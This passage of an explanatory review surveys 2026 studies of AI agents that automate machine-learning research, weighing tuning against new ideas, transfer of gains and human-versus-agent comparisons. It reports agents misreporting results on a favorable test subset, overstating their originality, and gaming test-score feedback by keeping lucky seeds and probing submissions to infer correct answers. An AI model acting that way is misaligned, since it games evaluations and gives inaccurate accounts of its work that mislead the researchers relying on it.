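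Parts can also depend on each other, as in an example from *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026). Each agent specialises in one part of a training program, such as the optimiser or the data, and the agents share a record of all experiments. One task was to improve a small language model that trains for at most 90 minutes. The model is scored on CORE, which combines results from a set of language tests, and a higher score is better.

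| Change | Score afterwards | Added gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified program | 0.1618 | – |
| Faster attention code | 0.1695 | 0.0077 |
| Training on more text in the time saved | 0.2029 | 0.0334 |
| Still more text | 0.2241 | 0.0212 |
| A learned preference for each word fragment | 0.2244 | 0.0003 |

If each change is credited in the order the table lists them, the attention code accounts for 12% of the total gain. But the extra text would probably not have fitted into 90 minutes without that code, so removing it in an ablation could eliminate nearly the whole gain. The two figures measure different things, and neither is the code's true share. The last gain is too small to take seriously without repeated runs, and the starting score also comes from a single run.

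The study's ablations remove parts of the search process. On a second task, which was to train the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes, the specialists made 16 improvements in 200 trials, but only 3 when they had no access to earlier results. Ten agents without specialties made 10 improvements, and a single agent made 14.

| Search process, 200 trials | Final error in bits per byte (start 1.0810) |
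|---|---|
| Specialists with a shared record | 1.0731 |
| Ten agents without specialties | 1.0745 |
| One agent | 1.0754 |
| Specialists without the record | 1.0774 |

These results suggest that a record of past experiments helps agents find improvements, though each row is one search. They do not show which edits produced the gain or why the record helped. Without the record, 61.5% of trials exceeded the evaluation time limit, compared with 19.0% with it, so it may have helped partly by showing agents that the current program was already close to the limit.

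### Tuning software against an agent that edits code

A more direct test gives ordinary tuning software the same computing time as an agent. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, using autoresearch, a task by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In autoresearch, an agent edits the training program of a language model with about 50 million weights, trains the model for five minutes, checks the score and tries again.

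The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions. Counting by byte allows a fair comparison between models that split text into different fragments. At 1 bit per byte, the model typically gives the correct next byte a probability of one half. Karpathy's starting program scores about 0.991, which corresponds to a typical probability of 50.3%. A score of 0.977 corresponds to 50.8%.

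Ferreira and colleagues extracted 14 settings from the program, including the network's depth, the batch size and four learning rates. They compared nine methods:

- Four were classical. One was random search, and the other three used earlier results to choose new settings.
- Four used a language model. Three of these could only choose values for the 14 settings, while the fourth could rewrite the training program.
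- One was a hybrid of classical tuning and a language model.

Each method had 24 hours of training time, enough for about 300 full runs, and the researchers ran each search with three seeds. They used the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B for the main comparison, then tried stronger models in the code-editing agent and the hybrid. The table shows the average and standard deviation of the best scores from the three searches.

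| Method | Best score (lower is better) | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |
| TPE, a classical method | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| CMA-ES, a classical method | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |

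TPE looks for settings that are common among its good runs and rare among its bad ones. TPE and the agent with Opus both lowered the starting score by about 0.014. TPE finished 0.0002 ahead, but with three searches each, the standard error of that difference is about 0.0019, so the result is a tie. The agent could change anything in the program, but it had no measurable advantage over adjusting 14 settings with TPE.

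This doesn't show that the agent only tuned, since two searches can reach the same score in different ways. Each score is also the best of hundreds of runs, so it is probably a little too good. The time limit didn't include the time spent running the language models.

The hybrid builds on CMA-ES, which draws new settings from a cloud around the most promising region and moves and reshapes the cloud after each result. In 30% of the runs, the language model is given the cloud and recent scores and may replace the suggested settings. In one run, it switched every layer from using a long stretch of the preceding text to using a short one, which saves memory, and rounded the batch sizes. That run set a new best score. Over the full search, however, the model chose the settings in 32% of the runs and produced 25% of the improvements, so its suggestions were no more successful than those of CMA-ES.

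With Opus, the hybrid beat TPE by 0.0029, or about 2.2 standard errors. With so few searches, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. A hybrid with a model of only 0.8 billion weights, which was used in just 10% of runs, did almost as well as the Opus hybrid, reaching 0.9744 over two searches. The gain may therefore come more from how the two methods share the search than from Opus's knowledge of machine learning.

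### What tuning alone achieves on scientific problems

Five minutes of training on one small program leaves little room for deeper ideas. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on Agent4Sci, their collection of 20 published benchmarks from fields such as chemistry, ecology and astronomy. An agent starts from the best published model that the researchers could reproduce and has 12 hours and eight GPUs to improve it.

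In a pilot with the original research code, the gains on 5 of 12 tasks were invalid, for instance because the agent reported results on only a favorable part of the test data. For the main experiment, the researchers hid the test data and had a separate agent compute the scores. A third agent checked the runs for misconduct and flagged none.

On every benchmark, at least one of four agents beat the published model, but Codex with GPT-5.4 did worse than the published model on four benchmarks and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on five. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average improvement, 10.4%, and Codex had the lowest, 4.4%. More than half of Opus's average came from two benchmarks, and its median improvement was about 5.6%.

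The agents mostly made familiar engineering changes, such as using different learning rates, larger networks and other pretrained models. They also overstated their originality. Claude Code repeatedly described a cosine learning-rate schedule as a creative breakthrough, though this way of gradually reducing the learning rate has been standard for years.

To test how much tuning alone could achieve, Zhong and colleagues gave Opus the same time and hardware on six benchmarks but allowed it only to run software that searched over the existing settings. It could not change the network or the training objective. The table compares the results with the average of four unrestricted runs and shows whether the published model's developers had already tuned it.

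| Benchmark | Published model already tuned | Unrestricted gain | Gain from tuning alone | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids (PFDelta) | Yes | 47.9% | 4.6% | 10% |
| Images of Mars (Mars-Bench) | Yes | 45.9% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Chemical mixtures (CheMixHub) | Yes | 11.6% | 1.4% | 12% |
| Dark-matter signals (TIDMAD) | No | 7.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| DNA activity (DART-Eval) | No | 6.1% | 2.7% | 44% |
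| Astronomical events (ATAT) | Yes | 0.5% | 0.2% | 40% |

The gains on ATAT are too small to interpret. On the other five benchmarks, tuning recovered almost half of the gain where the published model had used fixed settings, and about a tenth where its authors had already searched for good settings. Earlier tuning may have achieved the easy improvements, which would explain the difference. Six benchmarks with one tuning result each can't establish this pattern, but they show that the share of the gain due to tuning depends on how well the baseline was tuned.

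A gain that tuning can't produce doesn't have to come from a new idea. On Mars-Bench, much of the gain came from replacing one well-known object detector with another. On the power-grid benchmark, a network has to predict the state of an electrical grid, and the score measures how badly the predictions violate the balance of power. In two of four runs, Opus found a way to build that violation into the training objective and improved the score by about 65%. The other two runs improved it by about 31%. The difference suggests that the new objective mattered, although the runs may have differed in other ways.

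### Instructions that ask for ideas

Zhong and colleagues then added instructions meant to make the agents behave more like researchers. Each agent first had to review the literature in the role of a "crazy research scientist" who looks down on hyperparameter tuning. It also had to try its boldest ideas first, use all the GPUs, and ask itself once an hour whether it was still being creative.

Opus's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and it did better on 18 of the 20 benchmarks, which would be very unlikely by chance. Codex's average rose from 4.4% to 8.1%, but it did better on only 12 benchmarks, which could easily be luck. The researchers wrote the instructions after studying failures on these same benchmarks, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

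Some of the new proposals drew on the science of the problem. On the power-grid benchmark, Opus used the physical laws of circuits as the main training objective, which requires no labelled examples. It then used the network's prediction as a starting point for solving the grid equations. This raised the improvement from 64% to 91%. However, the score did not count computing time, and a standard solver can find the exact answer for grids of this size. A similar approach also worked without this loophole. In a three-day follow-up on a much larger grid, with a score that penalised slow answers, Codex combined a network with a solver and reduced the error by 99.5%.

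The new instructions changed the ideas but also led to fuller use of the hardware, and the resulting methods often used more computing power. On some image benchmarks, they took over ten times as long to make a prediction. On forest carbon forecasting, however, a new design improved the score by 35% with under 6 hours of GPU training time, while the earlier solution improved it by 15% with about 49 hours. Because the researchers added all the instructions at once, their experiment cannot separate the effect of better ideas from that of better hardware use.

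The instructions also forbade the agent from tuning the baseline or running it with several seeds. This saves time when searching for high scores, but it rules out the comparison that would show whether a new idea caused the gain.

### The case that architecture matters most

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) argues that agents do much more than tune hyperparameters. Two agents, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. Li attributes 94% of the variance in the scores to the choice of architecture and 6% to hyperparameters.

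The 94% comes from 838 of these experiments, which Li sorted into 12 groups by architecture. Each group combined a pretrained network that turns the video into numbers (the backbone) with a second network that follows those numbers over time. The calculation is

share explained = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

This share depends heavily on which architectures the agents tried. Suppose half of the runs use a poor architecture and average 0.6, half use a good one and average 0.9, and tuning gives the scores within each group a standard deviation of 0.03. Architecture then explains 96% of the variance. If the agents had never tried the poor architecture, the share would be zero, but the best result would be the same. The share can therefore be high even when all progress after the first sensible choice of architecture came from tuning.

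Li's other figures support this. The share falls to 50% when the sample has ten runs from each group, so that no architecture dominates. Among the 2,039 runs that used the winning backbone, the choice of the second network explains only 3.5%. So most of the effect comes from one decision, to use a backbone trained on video instead of still images. It was a good decision, but the agents tried it only after spending the first ten days on image models.

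The agents mostly chose from a fixed menu of six backbones, five second networks and four ways to combine their outputs, which gives 120 architectures. They went beyond it once, by joining three backbones, and the best such design ranked tenth. Tuning software could also search this kind of menu by treating the backbone as a setting with six possible values.

Much of the progress also came from repairs. The best score rose from 0.848 to 0.925 over three days in which people fixed four bugs. One bug had made the program ignore the agents' choice of training objective, and another had contaminated the test data for 8,730 experiments. The bugs do not explain the 94% figure, which comes only from runs after the repairs, but they do weaken the case that the search steadily found better designs throughout the campaign.

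Li also compares the agents with random search. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985 and random search's was 0.965. But the agents' count starts after the last bug fix, when they already had about 7,500 earlier experiments to learn from, while random search started with none. On a second dataset, architecture's share was 75%, but those 31 runs came from random search, so they aren't evidence of how agents choose. Li also has an interest in the outcome, since the experiments ran on Orze, a system named in the paper's contact address.

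*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for changes beyond tuning. It gave newer agents, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, four hours to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects. A fresh run of up to 12 hours then determined the score, on a scale where 0.1 matches the original program and 1 is the best possible result. Of the 263 submissions that changed something, 122 altered how the model learns, for example through its objective or training data, and averaged 0.226. The other 141, which changed things like model size or hyperparameters, averaged 0.126.

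The agents chose what to change, so the groups may differ in other ways. When agents had more time to reason, the share of submissions that altered learning rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. More reasoning could have improved the code as well as the choice of what to change. A cleaner test would assign the same agents to both kinds of change with equal budgets.

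A large gain from adding a component can also mean that the starting point was weak. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent raised accuracy on a standard image test by 27 percentage points. About four-fifths of that gain came from the first change it accepted, which gave each attention block a feedforward layer, a common component of attention-based networks. Later tuning added almost nothing. The agent had taken its ideas from published papers, so the gain came from a change in architecture but not from a new idea.

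### Where tuning ends

Researchers draw the line between tuning and ideas in different places. Ferreira and colleagues count how far back each layer attends as one of their 14 settings. Ning, Li and colleagues describe switching from one such pattern to another as a rewrite of the program, although both studies start from versions of Karpathy's code. Chi and colleagues group network size with hyperparameters, whereas many researchers would call it architecture. The split between settings and algorithms in Si and colleagues' 2026 experiments has the same problem, because the best "settings" recipe in mathematics also removed two corrections from the training algorithm.

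Even when people agree on the boundary between an idea and its tuning, the two can be inseparable. The faster attention code helped little until somebody changed one number, the amount of training text. An idea that works only at an unusual learning rate will seem useless to anyone who doesn't try that rate, and finding it is part of making the idea work.

A more useful question is what the same search effort would have achieved without the proposed change. On autoresearch, tuning 14 settings did as well as an agent that could rewrite the program. On the power-grid benchmark, tuning alone improved the score by about 5%, while unrestricted runs of the same agent improved it by 29% to 65%. The changes to the method clearly mattered there, though nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

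## Whether a gain carries over, and whether the experiments were needed

A change can beat a well-tuned baseline on the benchmark where it was found and still be of little use elsewhere. Agents search with small models and short runs because these need less compute, but the people who want the result usually train larger models for longer. Sometimes the gain carries over. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy's autoresearch agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved the training of a small language model. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, it trained 11% faster.

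### Why a gain can shrink or reverse

A model's loss during training often roughly follows the formula

loss after time t = floor + A × t^(−b)

The floor is the loss the model would approach with unlimited training, and the second term is the loss that further training could still remove. A change that only speeds up early learning lowers A, so its benefit shrinks as training goes on. Such a change may also raise the floor, for example by shrinking the network so that it can train on more text in ten minutes. In this invented example, b is 0.3.

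| Training time | Benefit of faster learning | Cost of the higher floor | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.080 | 0.030 | +0.050 |
| 1 hour | 0.047 | 0.030 | +0.017 |
| 1,000 minutes | 0.020 | 0.030 | −0.010 |

An agent that sees only ten-minute runs would keep this change.

Other changes solve a problem that only some models have. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* tested mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images. Accuracy was 0.68 points lower with mixup for a network with 5.8 million weights and ten kinds of image, but 0.77 points higher for one with 22 million weights and 100 kinds. The agent carried its old settings over to the larger network and rechecked them only after a person told it to.

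Short training runs partly predict the results of long ones. Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, trained 20 networks on written descriptions of molecules, once for five minutes and once for two hours. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.54. If the scores follow bell curves, about seven in ten pairs of networks keep their order, so a five-minute run can reveal large differences but often misorders networks with similar scores.

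Wijaya also tested whether 41 changes found by an agent transferred between molecules, proteins and English text. None made the score more than 1% worse, but this is weak evidence that the gains carried over. The agent's whole search had improved the score on English text by only about 2.6%, so a single change could lose its entire benefit and still stay within that 1%. The networks had about 9 million weights, and Wijaya did not test the changes on larger ones.

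### Six programs trained for longer

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested longer training directly in *Auto-Research Arena*. Their agents worked on a version of autoresearch with ten-minute runs, trying to reach a set quality with as little time, text or other resources as possible. The researchers then retrained six of the winning programs for an hour, alongside the original program.

At first the gains held up. After 30 minutes, one program had an error of 0.9593 bits per byte, which the original reached only after about 48 minutes. But its lead ended at about 51 minutes, and after an hour all six programs had higher errors than the original, ranging from 0.9365 to 0.9765 compared with 0.9295.

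Much of the reversal probably comes from the learning rate. Two of the programs lowered it to zero or almost zero within 24 to 27 minutes, after which they could hardly learn any more. This is a fault of the programs and is weak evidence about the ideas in them, which might still help with a schedule that fits the longer run. The agents also had not been trying to minimize the final error.

Chen and colleagues gave another agent a library of the discovered ideas and let it search again with one-hour runs. Its best program reached 0.9112 with the same number of weights as the original. This is good evidence that the ideas can be useful in longer training, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the library, since a one-hour search without it might also have beaten an unmodified program.

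### New tasks and larger models

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one. The score is

share of the gap recovered = (result − weak model) / (best possible result − weak model)

The agents' best method scored 0.97 on the chat data used in the search, 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, it found no statistically significant improvement. This was one early trial of one method, with simple scoring, so a modest benefit remains possible.

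Gains carried over better in a later project. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. According to Anthropic, the best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training.

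They also searched on the large model itself, so no transfer was needed. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the released model. Few groups have the resources to search at that scale.

Gains can carry over to new benchmarks that test the same abilities. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents spent 104 hours turning a raw model with 4 billion weights into a general assistant. Their assistant scored 67.3 on the tests used during development, and the developer's own version scored 66.5. On a second set of tests, which the agents did not know existed, their assistant scored 48.2 and the developer's scored 47.9.

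### Molecules and materials

The clearest measurements of whether gains carry over to new data come from chemistry. In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents improve programs that predict properties of molecules, such as how fast the liver clears a drug. Each search could change only one part of the program: the description of the molecules, the prediction model or the training data. They froze the version with the best validation score and tested it once on molecules whose properties the agents had never seen. The table shows the average improvement over a strong baseline for six of the nine searches.

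| Benchmark collection | Part changed | Validation gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDC, 22 properties | Model | 4.1% | 0.3% |
| TDC | Data | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| MoleculeNet, 10 properties | Model | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| Polaris, 4 properties | Model | 6.6% | 4.2% |
| Polaris | Description | 2.8% | −1.4% |
| Polaris | Data | 2.2% | −1.9% |

Ning and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. The 4.1% gain was the best of about 100 trials on a small validation set, so most of it was probably luck. They attribute the reversal in the last row to mismatched data, because the agents had added measurements from laboratory tests unlike those used for the Polaris test set. That is plausible, but the gain from the search that changed only the description of the molecules reversed almost as strongly, and that search added no data. Because the comparison covers only four properties, chance could explain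 both reversals.

Outside data can also greatly exaggerate a gain. Software rejected three of the datasets the agents proposed because they contained 64% to 89% of the test molecules. Data that passed this filter produced some of the largest real gains, including 17% on predicting which drugs a particular liver enzyme breaks down.

The same group got steadier results with materials. In *Auto Research for Materials*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 701 attempts to improve predictions of ten material properties. For each property, they used validation scores to choose from the baseline and three or four frozen changes. Nine of the ten choices were also the best on held-out data, whereas choosing at random would get about two right. One change to how the program represents materials had an average gain of 1.4% in validation but a loss of 3.0% on held-out data.

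Two differences from the molecule searches may explain the better record. Each validation score was an average over five splits of the data, which reduces the effect of luck. Many of the gains were also much larger. For example, predictions of one electronic property had 17% less error on held-out data. The one wrong choice was for a property with only 128 held-out cases.

### Could an agent have guessed the result?

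A gain that carries over may still not have required experiments, because a model may be able to write the winning program from what it learned in training. In the training-recipe search by Ning and colleagues, agents without the shared record of experiments still achieved almost half the gain of agents with it. However, they also built on the best program so far, which the experiments had identified.

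Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose a stricter test, the Discovery Certification Protocol. It has three gates:

1. **A sealed test of the gain.** Before the search starts, the researchers fix the task, the model, the budget and the smallest gain that counts. The agent hands in its final result before anyone reveals the score on hidden data. The result passes if the lower end of the confidence interval for its gain is at least that minimum.
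2. **Fresh agents without experimental results.** New copies of the agent get the same starting information, tools and budget, and every web page that the original agent read. They get neither its history nor any new measurements. Any valid method counts, and if one copy comes within a small margin of the original score, the claim fails.
3. **Truthful against uninformative feedback.** Pairs of agents continue from the same saved point. One gets the real results of its experiments, and the other gets messages with no measurements. The first must do better by a preset amount. A separate check on problems with known answers tests whether the wording of the empty messages affects performance.

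In the main audits, 96 fresh agents tried to reach the target at the second gate. If each has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that all 96 fail is (1 − p)^96. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 1%:

p = 1 − 0.01^(1/96) = 0.047

With zero successes, Ning and colleagues can be 99% confident that a fresh agent would succeed less than 4.7% of the time. This doesn't rule out a rare lucky guess, as the next table shows.

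| Fresh agents, all unsuccessful | Upper limit on p | Chance of at least one success if p is really 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.2% | 26% |
| 96 | 4.7% | 62% |
| 384 | 1.2% | 98% |

To pass the second gate in these audits, a claim needed zero successes and an upper limit of at most 5% on the agents' success rate, which takes at least 90 agents. But each extra agent is another chance for a lucky guess, and a single success means the claim is rejected. A result that agents can guess 1% of the time would have a 38% chance of passing with 96 agents and a 2% chance with 384. Because the verdict depends on the number of agents, the estimated success rate is more informative.

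A failed audit can also be useful. In one puzzle, agents had to pack the most valuable set of items within several limits. The original agent scored 0.9349, and a fresh agent with no feedback scored 0.9363. The original agent really did improve on the baseline of 0.9140, but the experiments weren't needed to get that improvement.

### Hard to guess and hard to repeat

Two audits used real data, one on the resistance of yacht hulls and one on radar signals from the upper atmosphere. Four yes-or-no choices, such as whether to rescale the data, gave 16 versions of a prediction program. The agent knew how well two versions worked, could measure eight more and had to predict the other six. Its score depended on how accurately the completed table of 16 results showed the effect of each choice.

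| | Yacht | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent's score | 0.768 | 0.655 |
| Score that counts as reaching the target | 0.718 | 0.605 |
| Best of 96 fresh agents without measurements | 0.464 | 0.417 |
| New runs with truthful feedback that reached the target | 9 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| New runs with uninformative feedback that reached the target | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Both results passed the first two gates, yet many new runs with truthful feedback missed the target. Measurements can be necessary without being sufficient, because an agent still has to choose informative versions to measure and make good predictions for the rest.

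The target is also one particular run's score minus a margin of 0.05. If that run was typical, about half of all new runs would score below it, so 16 of 30 is roughly the expected result. The lower rate for yachts suggests that the original run was better than most. At a rate of 9 successes in 30, a laboratory that ran five searches would still have about an 83% chance of reaching the target at least once.

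Both audits were inconclusive at the third gate. In the yacht audit, only one agent reached the target in nine of the pairs, and each time it was the agent given truthful feedback. A simple sign test gives p = 0.004, so the feedback very probably helped. However, the protocol requires confidence that truthful feedback raises the success rate by at least 30 percentage points, and the cautious 99% interval for the increase ran from −8 to 57 points. For the radar data, the interval ran from 9 to 78 points. One of the protected files had also changed during the yacht audit.

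Ning and colleagues ran all of these audits themselves, although the protocol calls for an independent body to approve the plan and hold the hidden data. The audits used small tasks, and no formal certificates were issued. Several tasks depend on hidden facts that only a measurement can reveal, so experiments are necessary almost by design. In the yacht and radar audits, software copied the measured values straight into the scored table, although copying alone would not have met either target.

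None of the audits covers an open-ended search for a new training method, where the answer is less obvious. For such a search, the second gate would need fairly little compute because the fresh agents run no scientific experiments. The third could need a lot. If each search takes 100 ten-minute runs, 30 new searches with truthful feedback need about 500 hours of GPU time.

### When the final score guides the search

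The protocol measures success by the final score. In *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that agents should not use that score to guide their work at all, because optimising it makes them overfit to the test conditions. Their model is fuzz testing, in which software feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to find bugs. Most inputs reveal no bug, so the fuzzer also records which parts of the program each input reached and uses this to choose the next one. He, Wang and colleagues want research agents to have a similar signal of progress, with separate, protected tests to decide what counts as a discovery.

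Their example uses simulated worlds with unknown physical laws. An agent designs experiments, observes how particles move and submits a law with an explanation. In 31 archived runs, He and colleagues found two patterns of failure. Some agents submitted laws that did not fit their own data. Others experimented only under conditions where a wrong law and the right one predict the same motion. One of these agents predicted every held-out path to within the noise but named the wrong force, so even a test on held-out data can miss such an error.

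They then also told an agent, after each experiment, how badly its current law fitted the data and which conditions it had already tried. The agent had to comment on both before continuing. In a world with three hidden kinds of particle, the agent without this information tried twelve laws and never got its error below twenty times the noise level. Its explanation scored 0.4, below the pass mark of 0.75. The agent with the information got stuck at the same point, but then decided to test whether the particles differed. It found all three kinds and scored 1.0.

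He and colleagues call this an existence proof and not an evaluation, since it compares two runs in a single world. It is also weak evidence for their claim about overfitting. The agent's law missed its own data by twenty times the noise, so it was underfitted. The readings seem to have helped by making the agent notice the bad fit.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case that fits the claim better. An agent was searching for a formula to describe a dataset. Within 7.3 minutes, it found one that explained 96% of the variation in the development data and 59% in a hidden test outside the range of those data. The agent kept improving the development score and eventually chose a formula that did worse on the hidden test. Bertran, Roth and Wu saw no such overfitting in hundreds of rounds of search, but their held-out data resembled the data used for selection. A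 large selection set reduces the effect of chance in which examples are included, but it can't show how a formula behaves outside their range.

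## Humans and machines on the same problem

A direct way to compare people with machines is to give both the same problem and see who gets the better result. The result depends on the quality of their ideas, but also on how fast each side works and how many ideas it tests. Suppose people and agents draw their ideas from the same bell curve of quality, and the people have time to test 10 while the agents test 400. By the best-of-N formula, the people's best idea should be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average and the agents' best about 3.0, so the agents would win easily even though their ideas are no better on average.

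### What a contest has to match

If the winner is to be the side with the better ideas, the two sides need equal conditions in at least five respects:

- Working time. A researcher's week has about 40 working hours, while an agent can work for all 168.
- Compute. A side that can train 16 models and combine their answers will usually beat a side that can train only one, whatever the idea.
- Feedback, meaning how often each side sees its score and on which data.
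- The number of attempts, including abandoned ones.
- The way each side's final entry is chosen. Ideally, both commit to one entry before anyone scores it on the final test data.

Even then, the side that writes better code has an advantage. Removing that advantage requires either having the same executor carry out both sides' ideas or assigning ideas to executors at random, as in the study where 43 people carried out human and machine ideas.

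AI4AI-Bench, the benchmark in which agents rewrite the training algorithms of ten research projects, meets most of these conditions but has no human participants. Each agent gets four hours on one GPU and can check a substitute score that takes little compute as often as it likes. A hidden program then scores the agent's final code and the project's original code under the same conditions. In 124 of 290 attempts, the agent's version scored below the original. Chi and colleagues point out that the original code is not an attempt by a human expert, so the results do not show how agents compare with people. Giving experts the same four hours would allow that comparison.

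### Skilled people and models on METR's tasks

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, gives the same tasks to skilled people and models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models usually match or beat those people on coding and optimisation tasks. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours, meaning they complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

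Good ideas can improve results on optimisation tasks, but so can repeatedly trying small changes and measuring the result. Tasks without a checkable answer depend more on judgement, and the models did worse on some of these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The first result directly concerns research ideas, but how bad it is depends on how many human proposals the same staff would have found useful. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks.

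Comparing a model with "a skilled person" also requires a decision about how to count people who fail. METR takes the human time for a task to be the average over successful attempts. Suppose two people solve a task in 4 and 6 hours and a third gives up after 10. The average success took 5 hours, but the three people together spent 20 hours to get two solutions, or 10 hours per solution. A model that solves the task looks twice as capable by the second measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts raises the models' horizons in METR's data by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves.

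METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a more tightly controlled pilot experiment, although it compares two models rather than people with machines. All participants worked on speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave each participant eight hours of active human time. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached after eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

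This is a measure of speed. The participants with Fable 5 may have had better ideas, or they may have tried the same ideas sooner because the model wrote working code more quickly. A list of the changes in each final script could show which. If both groups made the same changes, the newer model saved time without adding ideas.

### Two researchers and nine agents

In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, agents looked for ways to train a strong model from a weaker model's answers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports the agents' results alongside a human result. The scores are again shares of the gap recovered.

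| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Two researchers | Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Time | Seven days | Five days, 800 agent-hours in total |
| What they did | Tuned four published methods | Invented, tested and tuned methods |
| Starting point | Earlier research | The researchers' code for the published methods |
| Best score on the chat data | 0.23 | 0.97 |

The agents' work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' total. Anthropic describes the agents' five days as additional to the researchers' time, since the agents began where the researchers had stopped.

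The difference in tasks matters more than the difference in hours. The researchers were setting a baseline, so they tuned other people's published methods rather than testing new ideas of their own. The experiment shows that agents can improve greatly on well-tuned published methods in less than a week. It is unknown whether two researchers would have got as far with 800 hours and permission to invent something.

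People also contributed to the agents' ideas by giving each agent a different, loosely described research direction in the more successful of two set-ups. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the strong model on its own answers, and their final score was lower. Each set-up had only one team of nine agents, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it is consistent with other studies that found little variety in machine ideas.

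The agents also had unusually generous feedback. They could submit predictions for the test data as often as they liked and see the score each time, so they could use test scores to choose which models to keep. One agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Agents also worked out correct answers from the scores. In a task with two possible answers, an agent can change a single prediction and see whether the score rises. Agents did this for the five test items they were least sure about. Only a very strict limit of around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours suppressed such tricks.

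Some of the 0.97 may therefore be luck or cheating, but probably not most of it, because the method did almost as well on the mathematics data, which was not used in the search. Most of the human-tuned methods scored around 0.2 on that data. The method's lead on coding was smaller. For both tests, Wen and colleagues allowed new hyperparameters but no changes to the method.

### What the agents' ideas were like

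The chat data consist of pairs of chatbot answers, and the weak model labels one answer in each pair as better. One of the stronger methods, which scored 0.78 on these data, estimates when the weak model is likely to be wrong. It combines the weak model's label with the strong model's own prediction, trains the strong model on the result, and repeats the cycle with the improved model.

Suppose the weak model prefers answer A and is right 70% of the time on pairs like this one, while the strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better. Bayes' rule multiplies the two pieces of evidence:

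odds that A is better = (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.7 / 0.3) = 0.58

These odds correspond to a probability of 37%, so the method now leans towards B and has overruled the weak model.

Wen and colleagues chose this method for the test on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The strong model's preferences on the production data were too slight to correct many labels. If the strong model gives A a 50% chance, the first fraction in the formula is 1, the probability stays at 70%, and the weak model's label stands. The researchers had asked the strong model only for a letter, A or B, and suspect that letting it reason first would have produced clearer preferences. The test may have failed because of how they implemented the idea, or because the idea depends on a feature of the small models the agents were using when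 they found it.

Combining uncertain labels in this way is a familiar kind of idea, but the agents also found less familiar ones. Wen and colleagues describe one method, Overlap Density, as alien. It scored 0.75, and it keeps a training example if its weak label can be predicted from the strong model's internal representation and agrees with the labels of similar examples. They also write that agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail, which suggests that human judgement would have ruled out some good ideas. This evidence would be much stronger if they had written down their predictions beforehand.

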